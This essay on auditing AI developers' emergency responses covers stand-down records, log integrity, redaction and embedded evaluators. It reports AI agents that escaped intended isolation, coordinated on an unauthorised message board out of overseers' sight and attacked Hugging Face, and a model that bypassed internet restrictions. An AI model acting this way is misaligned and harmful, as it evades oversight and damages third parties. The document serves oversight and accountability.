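On 5 July 2026, security staff at OpenAI found signs that an unauthorised user had taken control of a service that supplied software to the company's agents. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. On 7 July, the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, agents had internet access again by 00:06 on 8 July.

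The staff had repaired the damage they knew about. But the leaders of the response didn't realise that agents had also been using the service to exchange messages, so they returned to normal operations without knowing which activity had to end first.

### A record for each change of state

A developer can treat an emergency as a sequence of states:

> normal → exception opened → contained → recovering → normal

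An exception is open once someone has granted extra access, switched off a safeguard or imposed an emergency measure. The incident is contained when the offending activity has stopped, although the exceptions and emergency measures may still be in force. During recovery, the developer restarts work under restrictions. Each change of state is a decision and needs its own record, for example:

| Change | Who decides, and under what authority | Evidence | Expiry | Who checks |
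|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to exception opened | Duty manager, under the incident plan | The alert, and why ordinary access isn't enough | 18:00 the same day | A second manager, by the next morning |
| Exception opened to contained | Head of the response, under the incident plan | Runs ended, credentials refused, no further traffic | Review after 24 hours | The team that runs the network gateway |
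| Contained to recovering | An executive outside the response team, under the restart policy | Tests of each repair, and a list of the work that may restart | A review date for each remaining restriction | Testers who didn't make the repairs |
| Recovering to normal | The same executive, under the restart policy | A quiet period with agents running, and a closing record for every exception | None, but the record names the conditions it depends on | An auditor |

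If the activity starts again, the developer should record the return to an earlier state as a new entry and leave the old entries unchanged. An outsider can then see that the first attempt to stand down failed.

Security guidance already recommends parts of this. The 2012 edition of NIST's incident-handling guide advises organisations to consider how long each containment measure will last, such as an emergency workaround to be removed in four hours or a temporary one to be removed in two weeks. NIST replaced that edition in 2025 and tied the new advice to a general cybersecurity framework. Under that framework, organisations should confirm that systems are back to normal, declare the end of recovery based on criteria, and complete the documentation.

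The nuclear industry is stricter about who may approve an exception. Under the American rule 10 CFR 50.54, a plant may depart from its licence in an emergency if safety immediately requires it, but at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. An AI developer could likewise name the roles that may open each kind of exception. After the July attack, OpenAI promised to clarify who decides whether to pause activity or isolate systems, and who approves restoration.

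Like other log entries, these records should be written at the time of the event. Brandes argues that readers can't tell a later record from a rationalisation. American courts apply a similar rule to government agencies, generally judging a decision by the grounds the agency gave at the time. Brandes also cites some evidence that the worry is realistic, from a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or even falsifying them.

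Brandes also wants the record to state what the new status depends on. For example, a July decision to return to normal might depend on a software patch staying in place. If an engineer removes the patch in October, anyone who reads the decision can tell that it no longer applies.

### Why "it stopped" is harder to prove than "it happened"

One reliable log entry can prove that an agent sent data out on Tuesday, but to prove that no agent has done so since, the developer has to account for every agent, machine, credential and network route, including any its staff have forgotten.

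OpenAI had this problem in July. By 23 July it had reports that all work with the family of models mainly responsible for the attack had shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version that was generating little traffic. According to its technical report, it also stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. An outsider could therefore date the end of the activity to 23, 25 or 29 July.

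The safest way to avoid such surprises is to start from an inventory. The developer lists every saved version of the model, every machine that could run it and every credential issued to it, and looks for a closing record for each. Starting from the runs that staff remember stopping would miss the ones they forgot. The closing records differ for each kind of activity:

- *Processes.* The system that schedules runs should record when each one ended, and a later scan should confirm that nothing restarted it.
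- *Credentials.* A revocation entry shows that someone cancelled a password or key, but access already granted may last until it expires. The developer should try the old credential and log the refusal.
- *Computing use and outside traffic.* Both should return to a baseline that the developer defined before it looked at the new figures.
- *Model access.* The storage system should list every copy of the model and who may open it. "Restricted" and "deleted" are different claims, and only the second requires evidence that no copies remain.

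The refused credential is especially good evidence because it leaves an entry of its own. An auditor doesn't have to infer anything from silence.

Records from other companies can support the developer's account, though each has blind spots:

| Record | Usual writer | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | The company that rents out the machines | How long each machine ran | What the machine was doing, and machines the developer owns |
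| Power readings | The data-centre operator | A large training run stopping | A few leftover agents |
| Network logs | The network provider | Connections to outside addresses after the stated end | Activity that stays inside the cluster |
| Identity-provider logs | The service that handles sign-ins | When an account closed, and any later attempts to use it | Credentials that another system issued |

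A cluster's total power use can't reliably reveal that one server is still running an agent. If 1,000 servers draw 10 kilowatts each, the cluster uses 10 megawatts. One server accounts for 0.1% of that, which ordinary fluctuations would hide.

The baseline can also change during an emergency. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covered (running a model, as opposed to training it). Work that once used 100 units of computing would now use about 120. A return to 100 might mean that the agents were doing a sixth less work, or that the monitoring was off.

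### How long to wait

A quiet period is better evidence the longer it lasts. Suppose the offending activity, while it continues, leaves visible signs at random, at an average rate of *λ* per day. The chance of seeing none for *t* days even though the activity continues is:

> *P*(no signs) = e^(−*λt*)

If a sign appears every three days on average, *λ* is 1/3. Even if the emergency were continuing, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no signs for three days, so three quiet days are weak evidence that it has ended. After nine quiet days, that chance falls to 5%. As a rough rule, the developer should wait three times the average gap between signs. If its monitors catch only half of the signs, the wait doubles to 18 days.

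The 5% is the chance of seeing no signs if the activity is continuing, so it doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the activity has stopped. The formula also assumes that signs appear at random, so it fails if an attacker deliberately avoids leaving signs for a month.

Days when the agents aren't running shouldn't count toward the quiet period, because a switched-off cluster is quiet whether or not the repairs worked. Recovery therefore needs to be a separate state, in which the developer restarts a small part of the work under close watch and the quiet period begins. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, the preceding two days offered almost no evidence of how agents would behave in the rebuilt environment.

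### Withdrawing temporary exceptions

Hospitals have long faced a similar problem when a doctor urgently needs the file of a patient she isn't assigned to. Many record systems therefore have a "break-glass" function, named after the glass over a fire alarm. It opens the file immediately, records who used it and usually prompts the user for a reason, and someone reviews the use afterwards. American health privacy rules require covered organisations to have a procedure for reaching electronic patient data in an emergency, and a way to record and examine activity in the systems that hold it.

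Reviewing each use of emergency access is practical only if emergencies are rare. If staff use it every day because their ordinary permissions are too narrow, reviewers will start approving entries without reading them. A developer that sees this happening should fix the ordinary permissions.

The review also doesn't end the emergency access. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes a control that has the system automatically remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts after a set time. This is safer than relying on an engineer to remember when an incident ends. The system should still log the expiry, because a timer can fail too.

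In the March example, suppose the developer gave the testers six temporary permissions on the research cluster, each usable only through its own account. The developer later claims to have withdrawn all six by midnight on 3 March. The permission server's log contains six grants but only five revocations.

Nothing shows that this log is complete, so outsiders can't confirm or refute the claim. The developer may have forgotten the sixth permission, or the log may have lost the entry. The email in Zhao's case has the same problem, because its approval may have been in the lost hour.

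The identity provider's history for the sixth account could show whether the permission was withdrawn. If the provider disabled the account at 18:20 on 3 March and never enabled it again, the tester could no longer use the permission, and the auditor can count it as withdrawn. A successful sign-in on 9 March would contradict the claim. A screenshot from April showing a disabled account is much weaker evidence, since the developer could have disabled it that morning.

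Safeguards that the developer switched off need a closing record as well. For the March test, waiver W-6 allowed the content filter to be off from 1 to 3 March. The filter didn't come back on automatically when the waiver expired. An engineer had to change the configuration, and the auditor needs the log entry for that change.

A filter that is on may still not work, because someone changed a rule during the test or because the filter stopped receiving traffic. The developer should send it a harmless file that it ought to block, and log the result. If the filter blocks the file at 09:15 on 4 March, the developer can show that it worked from then on, but has only the configuration record as evidence for the hours between midnight and 09:15.

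### Lifting or renewing emergency measures

After the July attack, OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test, cut connections from its research clusters and required stronger isolation for the remaining work. Each measure needs a separate decision to end it, because the measures may end at different times and for different reasons. If OpenAI only announced that the emergency was over, outsiders would not know which measures still applied.

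Public accounts can easily omit such decisions. OpenAI's technical report says that the company "initially" denied these workloads all outbound network access, which implies that someone relaxed the rule later. The report doesn't say when this happened or who approved it, though the company may well have an internal record.

The developer could keep a register with one line for each measure, listing its purpose, owner, next review date and latest decision. If the review date passes without a decision, the register should raise an alert but keep the measure in place, since a block that lapses because someone was away could restart the incident. OpenAI was similarly cautious when it did not automatically clear its lower-risk cyber tests to resume.

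Extra powers for staff, such as an engineer's emergency access, should end unless someone renews them. In general, a missed review should leave the system in its safer condition, so a block should usually stay on.

Extra surveillance falls partly into each group. A monitor that watches agents can usually stay on, but during an emergency a company may also start reading its employees' messages. That power should lapse unless someone renews it.

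Developers sometimes make emergency measures permanent. For models above a certain capability, OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning and actions in all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks.) From 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of its Astra model with tools. When a developer makes a measure permanent, it should write the measure into a new version of the policy and close the emergency entry. Otherwise, normal rules never return, and staff have to remember which emergency orders still apply.

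### Reporting safeguards that worked

American nuclear plants must report emergencies even when their safeguards work. A reactor protection system shuts a reactor down when measurements cross a safety limit. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.73, the operator generally has 60 days to submit a written report after the system activates, whether a person or a machine triggered it. The rule exempts activations that were part of a planned test.

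The report must describe the plant's condition before the event, the sequence of events with dates and times, the causes, the corrective actions and any similar past events. If a failure disabled part of a safety system, the operator must also estimate how long it took to return that part to service. This estimate provides much the same information as a stand-down record.

An AI developer under such a rule would have to report a successful emergency stop as well as a breach. Outsiders would learn how often the safeguards were triggered, and the developer couldn't publish only the incidents that made it look good. The exemption for planned tests would also give the developer a reason to register tests in advance.

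The rule would need a higher threshold for AI. Reactor shutdowns are rare, while an agent's permission gate may block thousands of actions a day, many of them harmless. Requiring a report for every block would overwhelm the regulator. It would make more sense to require a report when a developer stops a whole test, disconnects a cluster or suspends a model.

### The pauses of 2026

Three announcements in the second half of 2026 can be read as claims about emergency measures. In each, a company said it had stopped some of its own work, and outsiders had to take its word for what stopped and when it resumed.

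On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release. It described the pause in the past tense and gave no start or end date. It also said that its largest planned RL run was on hold and that many Astra workloads would stay paused until they met new security requirements. Eight days later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that the largest run was still on hold and that some research work was slowly resuming. A later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*, said that the hold on the largest run ended on 28 August.

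Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It is unclear whether the external evaluations have resumed.

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, announced that training had resumed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that RL training and internal inference restarted on 1 October. Anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would therefore have thought that the pause was still in force for 22 days after the restart.

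| Claim | What has resumed | What would let an outsider check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two-week pause in RL training (August) | The company's wording implies that training resumed, but gives no date | A list of the affected runs, with the time each stopped and restarted |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run on hold | OpenAI says that the hold ended on 28 August | The restart decision and the safety evidence behind it |
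| Anthropic: external evaluations halted, higher-risk environments paused | Unclear for the evaluations; the company described the training pause as lasting several weeks | The outside evaluators' own access logs, and a list of the environments |
| OpenAI: pause after the September incident | RL training and internal inference, on 1 October | Run records, and an outside test of the repairs before the restart |

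The September claim is the easiest to test because it has dates and names the kinds of work that restarted. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the original announcement covered training, evaluation and inference with tools for the most capable models. The sentence about the restart doesn't mention evaluation, so the scope of the restart is still uncertain. An auditor would want a list of everything that stopped, with a restart decision or "still paused" next to each item.

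An auditor with access to the company's systems could check the pause in several ways. The scheduler's log should contain no RL runs on the named models between the two dates. Training runs save copies of the model at regular intervals, so there should be a matching gap in those copies. If the developer rents its machines, the provider's records can confirm whether the machines assigned to those runs were idle or doing something else.

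Total power use wouldn't show whether training was paused, because a data centre can use as much power during a pause as before it. OpenAI used its pause for "high-compute red-teaming", in which its own agents attacked the restricted environments to find weaknesses.

Proving that training stopped for 11 days also wouldn't show that restarting was justified. OpenAI says that its agents found unknown flaws and that it fixed them before the restart. To check this, an outsider would need the test results and a retest by someone outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes.

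### Deleting data without destroying evidence

During an emergency, a developer may collect far more data than usual, such as full transcripts, staff messages and files that agents took from other companies. Once the emergency is over, the developer has good reasons to delete much of it. European data protection law lets organisations keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. The files' owners may also want them deleted, and the next intruder could steal any copy that remains.

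The same data may be the only evidence of what happened. If a developer deletes it promptly, an outsider can't tell whether the aim was to protect people's privacy or to get rid of an embarrassing record. European law addresses part of this conflict by exempting data needed for legal claims from the right to erasure.

Clean-up can also destroy evidence by accident. OpenAI says that rebuilding its software service in July cleared the agents' message board as a side effect. But staff had saved a copy of the old service's storage the day before. OpenAI's later timeline dates the first message to 12 May, probably based on that copy. Without it, the investigation might have begun with the messages from July.

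The developer should therefore end the collection and decide separately how long to keep the existing data. It can switch off the extra surveillance on the day the emergency ends, move the data to restricted storage, and log everyone who opens it. Keeping the data this way is a *preservation hold*. Like other emergency measures, it needs an owner, a reason and a review date, because without them a temporary archive of employees' messages could easily last for years.

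The team whose conduct is under investigation shouldn't decide what to delete. Someone else, such as the company's lawyers together with an outside investigator, can separate the data the inquiry needs from the rest. For the March test, the inquiry needs the destination and outcome of every attempted transfer, but probably not the contents of unrelated messages that passed through the same monitor.

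Each deletion should leave a record of the kind of data deleted, the period it covered, who approved the deletion and why. If the developer logs only a fingerprint of each message and stores the text elsewhere, it can delete the text without breaking the hash chain. Anyone who later finds another copy can check it against the fingerprint. But fingerprints of short or predictable messages are a privacy risk, because an outsider can guess the text, hash the guess and see whether it matches.

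A model involved in an attack raises a similar problem. Investigators may need to run it again to find out why it behaved as it did, but someone could misuse any copy that is kept. OpenAI says it moved the affected models to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Evidence for this would include the list of copies, the access log for the restricted storage, and the decision on how long the company will keep the copies.

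## Who may see the logs, and on what terms

Complete, well-protected records of an attack are of little use to outsiders if the developer alone decides which records they can read. Publishing everything would expose secrets and personal data, so most proposals give a small number of outsiders restricted access. What these outsiders can establish depends on the restrictions.

### Five routes to a confidential log

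| Route | What the outsider can verify | What the outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| A written summary | Whether it is consistent with itself and with public records | That it matches the underlying records |
| A dataset the developer selects | Whether the supplied entries support the claim and, given checkpoints, whether they are unaltered | That the developer didn't leave out unfavourable entries |
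| Reading on site | Any entry the outsider asks for and has time to read | That the screen shows the original log |
| Queries the outsider writes | Patterns across the whole log, including missing outcomes | That the query ran unchanged on the real log |
| Direct access to the systems that hold the records | All of this, plus leads from one system to another | That there are no other relevant systems |

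In the March test, the control log recorded 197 of the 200 attempts, all unsuccessful, and omitted the other three. Someone summarizing the log could truthfully write that it contains no successful transfers, and a dataset of the 197 entries would pass every integrity check. Someone reading the log on site would find the gap only if they also asked for the testers' list, whereas a query comparing the log with that list would find it in seconds.

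Time is the main problem with reading on site. At five seconds per entry, one person would need 87 eight-hour days to read half a million entries. For comparison, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher on a review of OpenAI's monitoring that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who saw internal code and documentation on company devices that stayed in the building.

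Queries are faster, but the developer usually runs them, so outsiders have to trust the answers. An *enclave*, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into, can reduce the trust required. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that an enclave normally protects one user from an untrustworthy cloud provider. To protect two users from each other, both must agree in advance on the open-source code that the enclave will run. Researchers have used this approach to test AI models, and it would suit logs too. The agreed code could first compute the log's Merkle root and compare it with an outside checkpoint, so that the developer couldn't supply a doctored copy. It would then run the query and release only the answer. An outsider who asked enough narrow questions could still reconstruct much of a confidential log, so the two sides would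 need to agree on limits.

Direct access lets an auditor follow an unexpected lead without asking permission. In October 2026, METR wrote that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, as Mother Jones reports. A read-only account is enough for an audit of logs, and it protects the auditor from suspicion of having changed anything. The systems should also record what the auditor opens, but the team under examination shouldn't see that record during the audit because it would reveal what the auditor suspects.

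### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues) grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors need more access at higher levels, potentially including model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

- *AAL-1* is the peak of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
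- *AAL-2* is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company as a whole.
- *AAL-3* takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems and processes. It isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- *AAL-4* would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had materially deceived them. This isn't feasible yet either.

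These levels don't map neatly onto the five routes, but an auditor who sees only a dataset the developer selected will struggle to get beyond AAL-1, because the selection is a kind of statement by the company. AAL-4 would require at least one record from outside the company, because Zhao's proof also applies to a set of logs whose writers all answer to the same management.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A conclusion that safeguards still work might lapse within weeks for this reason, but a verdict on whether they worked during three days in March wouldn't.

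### Who keeps the copy

An auditor often arrives months after an attack and reads a copy of the log. Someone outside the team under investigation should make that copy, preferably before anyone rebuilds the affected systems. They should immediately compute its hash and send the hash to another party. As with other data under a preservation hold, whoever keeps the copy should record who opens it, and investigators should work from a duplicate.

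A developer that holds the only copy of the logs can delete it. If an auditor holds it instead, the auditor becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) has disclosed two near-misses. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to its account for running public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR responded by spending more on security. It is safer for the auditor to hold an encrypted copy and for a third party, such as a law firm, to hold the decryption key. The developer then can't destroy the evidence, and someone who breaks into the auditor's systems can't read it.

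The copy has to last at least as long as someone could reasonably dispute the claim. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, while American auditors of listed companies must keep their working papers for seven years. Very short periods are risky because people often discover incidents late. The agents' message board at OpenAI began on 12 May, so deleting everything after 30 days would have erased its first message almost a month before the July attack.

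A court can override a developer's deletion schedule with a *preservation order*. One side in a lawsuit requests the order, and the judge specifies which data the other side must keep. The company must then switch off automatic deletion for that data until the court lifts the order. In American federal courts, the duty to preserve relevant evidence begins earlier, once a company can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. If the company loses electronic evidence through carelessness, the court can order measures to repair the harm. If it meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable to the company.

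In May 2025, a judge hearing copyright claims by news publishers ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments to users. The continuing obligation ended that September. Private auditors can't issue such orders, so their contracts with a developer should give them the right to demand that it preserve logs.

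### Redacting entries without hiding the redaction

A Merkle tree lets a developer withhold some entries and still prove that the rest are unchanged. In the eight-entry toy log, suppose entries 5 and 6 contain a customer's files. The developer supplies the other six entries in full and replaces these two with a single number, 89, which combines their hashes. The auditor hashes the six entries and rebuilds the tree with the same rule as before (multiply the left number by 3, add the right number and keep the last two digits):

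| Part of the log | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 and 2 | 3 × 41 + 7 = 130 | 30 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 3 × 86 + 23 = 281 | 81 |
| Entries 1 to 4 | 3 × 30 + 81 = 171 | 71 |
| Entries 7 and 8 | 3 × 94 + 66 = 348 | 48 |
| Entries 5 to 8 | 3 × 89 + 48 = 315 | 15 |
| Root | 3 × 71 + 15 = 228 | 28 |

The root matches the checkpoint, so the six entries are genuine and the auditor knows where the two withheld entries belong. With a real hash function, the developer is also committed to the withheld entries, so it can't substitute more flattering ones if a judge later orders it to produce them.

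A developer can often protect privacy without withholding whole entries. If it hashes each field separately, it can reveal the time, the destination and the gate's decision but hide the file name. It also has to add a long random number to each field before hashing, so that nobody can guess short values such as "blocked" from their hashes.

The proof can't show whether a redaction was justified. A developer could redact the only entry that records a breach by calling it a trade secret, and the tree would still produce the right root. The auditor would have to return "undecidable", because checking a claim about every attempt requires the outcome of every attempt. A spot check would probably miss the breach. If an independent reader opens ten of 50 withheld entries at random, the chance of finding the one that records it is only 20%. Someone the developer doesn't control should therefore read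 every withheld entry.

Withholding evidence from the auditor does more damage than leaving it out of the published report. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summarised or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators. Readers should at least know when something has been left out. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the review of its monitoring, while the public received a broad summary. CNA reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. METR had more freedom in its August report on the Hugging Face attack. It stated there that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted (reprinted in beSpacific, 2026).

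### Personal data, trade secrets and rivals

An auditor checking whether safeguards held seldom needs to know people's names. The developer can replace each name with a code that stays the same in every log, so the auditor can still follow one account from the permission server to the mail gateway. Approval records also need the signer's role to let the auditor check that whoever signed a waiver was entitled to. Under European law, coded data still counts as personal if someone can link the codes back to people, so it needs restricted storage and a deletion date.

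Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an assessor can't forget what they have read. CNA reports that AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The worry is reasonable in such a small field. The Decoder reports that METR alone has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. For AI audits, they suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They further suggest having an AI model summarise material too sensitive to share, but the auditor would again be relying on a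 summary unless they could check the model's work.

Some findings would help attackers if they were published too soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That makes sense for an unpatched vulnerability, but without a deadline it could delay bad news indefinitely. The assessor could publish the verdict at once and withhold the technical details until the developer has fixed the flaw.

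### METR's proposal for investigations after incidents

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they deceived anyone. They would also examine the causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address those causes.

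METR asked for investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to find out how often similar incidents happened during training

For an even more thorough investigation, researchers would retrain models without parts of the training data to see what changed. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

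This access would suit an inquiry into why agents misbehaved. To check whether the safeguards held, investigators would also need the records from the gate, the permission server and the network gateway.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. The company presents the pilots partly as fulfilling a White House accord it had signed. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The pilots offer less access than that.

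| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
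| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own platform |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing, devices and workspace. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can read safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). They can request more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI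 uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limitation, because agents running inside the company can attack before the company releases the model they run on. The public would then have to rely on the committee.

Apollo is to assess four claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert their controls during internal use. Checking this claim requires complete records of the models and periods in scope, because it covers every action. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. But only OpenAI can see what it has withheld, so Apollo can't easily check whether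 OpenAI is keeping to the agreement.

Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. Apollo may well need that right, because researchers at the safety group Nightingale think the restrictions could prevent a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

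According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI concedes that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. thezvi welcomes the pilots but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a large gap for anyone who wants to know whether OpenAI stood down after an emergency.

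OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR, the American public radio network, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, Boise State Public Radio reports. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic moved earlier and chose a much larger firm, Accenture. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and can verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. This is closer to what outsiders need to check that controls held under attack and stood down afterwards.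 But Anthropic also says many details are still open, including what information the evaluators may see and how they should report.

The main objection is that Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). An unfavourable finding about either developer could therefore cost Accenture business.

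On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes three of these conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. Accenture appears not to meet the condition on other commercial business.

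Anthropic says Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI is an advantage. It says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The arrangement isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's plan to bring in other evaluators, possibly including METR, which would use its own funds.

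David Sacks, a former White House adviser, doubts that METR is independent, citing its links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, none of its funding comes from AI companies or their executives, but Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) points out that it depends on the companies for access to models and large amounts of free use. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

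## What outsiders could establish about the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. From 8 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. It announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), four days before anyone connected the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, the two companies matched their records the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

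### What METR agreed to investigate

METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits between the end of July and 16 August.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators therefore set out to explain the agents' behaviour, not to check whether safeguards held or the company stood down, although their evidence is relevant to both.

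OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that the period starts on 26 June because a model gained administrator access that day to the server that agents used as a message board, and ends on 13 July because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. The period leaves out May, when agents were already using such boards, and 19 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems and the company noticed.

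METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free API credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They requested datasets and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could freely describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the published report.

### From 285 transcripts to about 1,300

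OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board. Fifteen of them concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the transcript of the agent that wrote the message for only three of the 15. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It also checked about 300 messages about the attack, and estimated that the roughly 285 transcripts held about 30% of the activity.

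This was the accountants' test for completeness, checking the board against the transcripts as accountants check customer orders against the sales ledger. It also got the investigators more transcripts. In early August, METR proposed a much broader set of data, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set and disclose its limits, because collecting the rest would take substantial time. In its next draft, METR warned that most of the relevant activity was probably missing. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some were already in the first set, so the total came to about 1,300.

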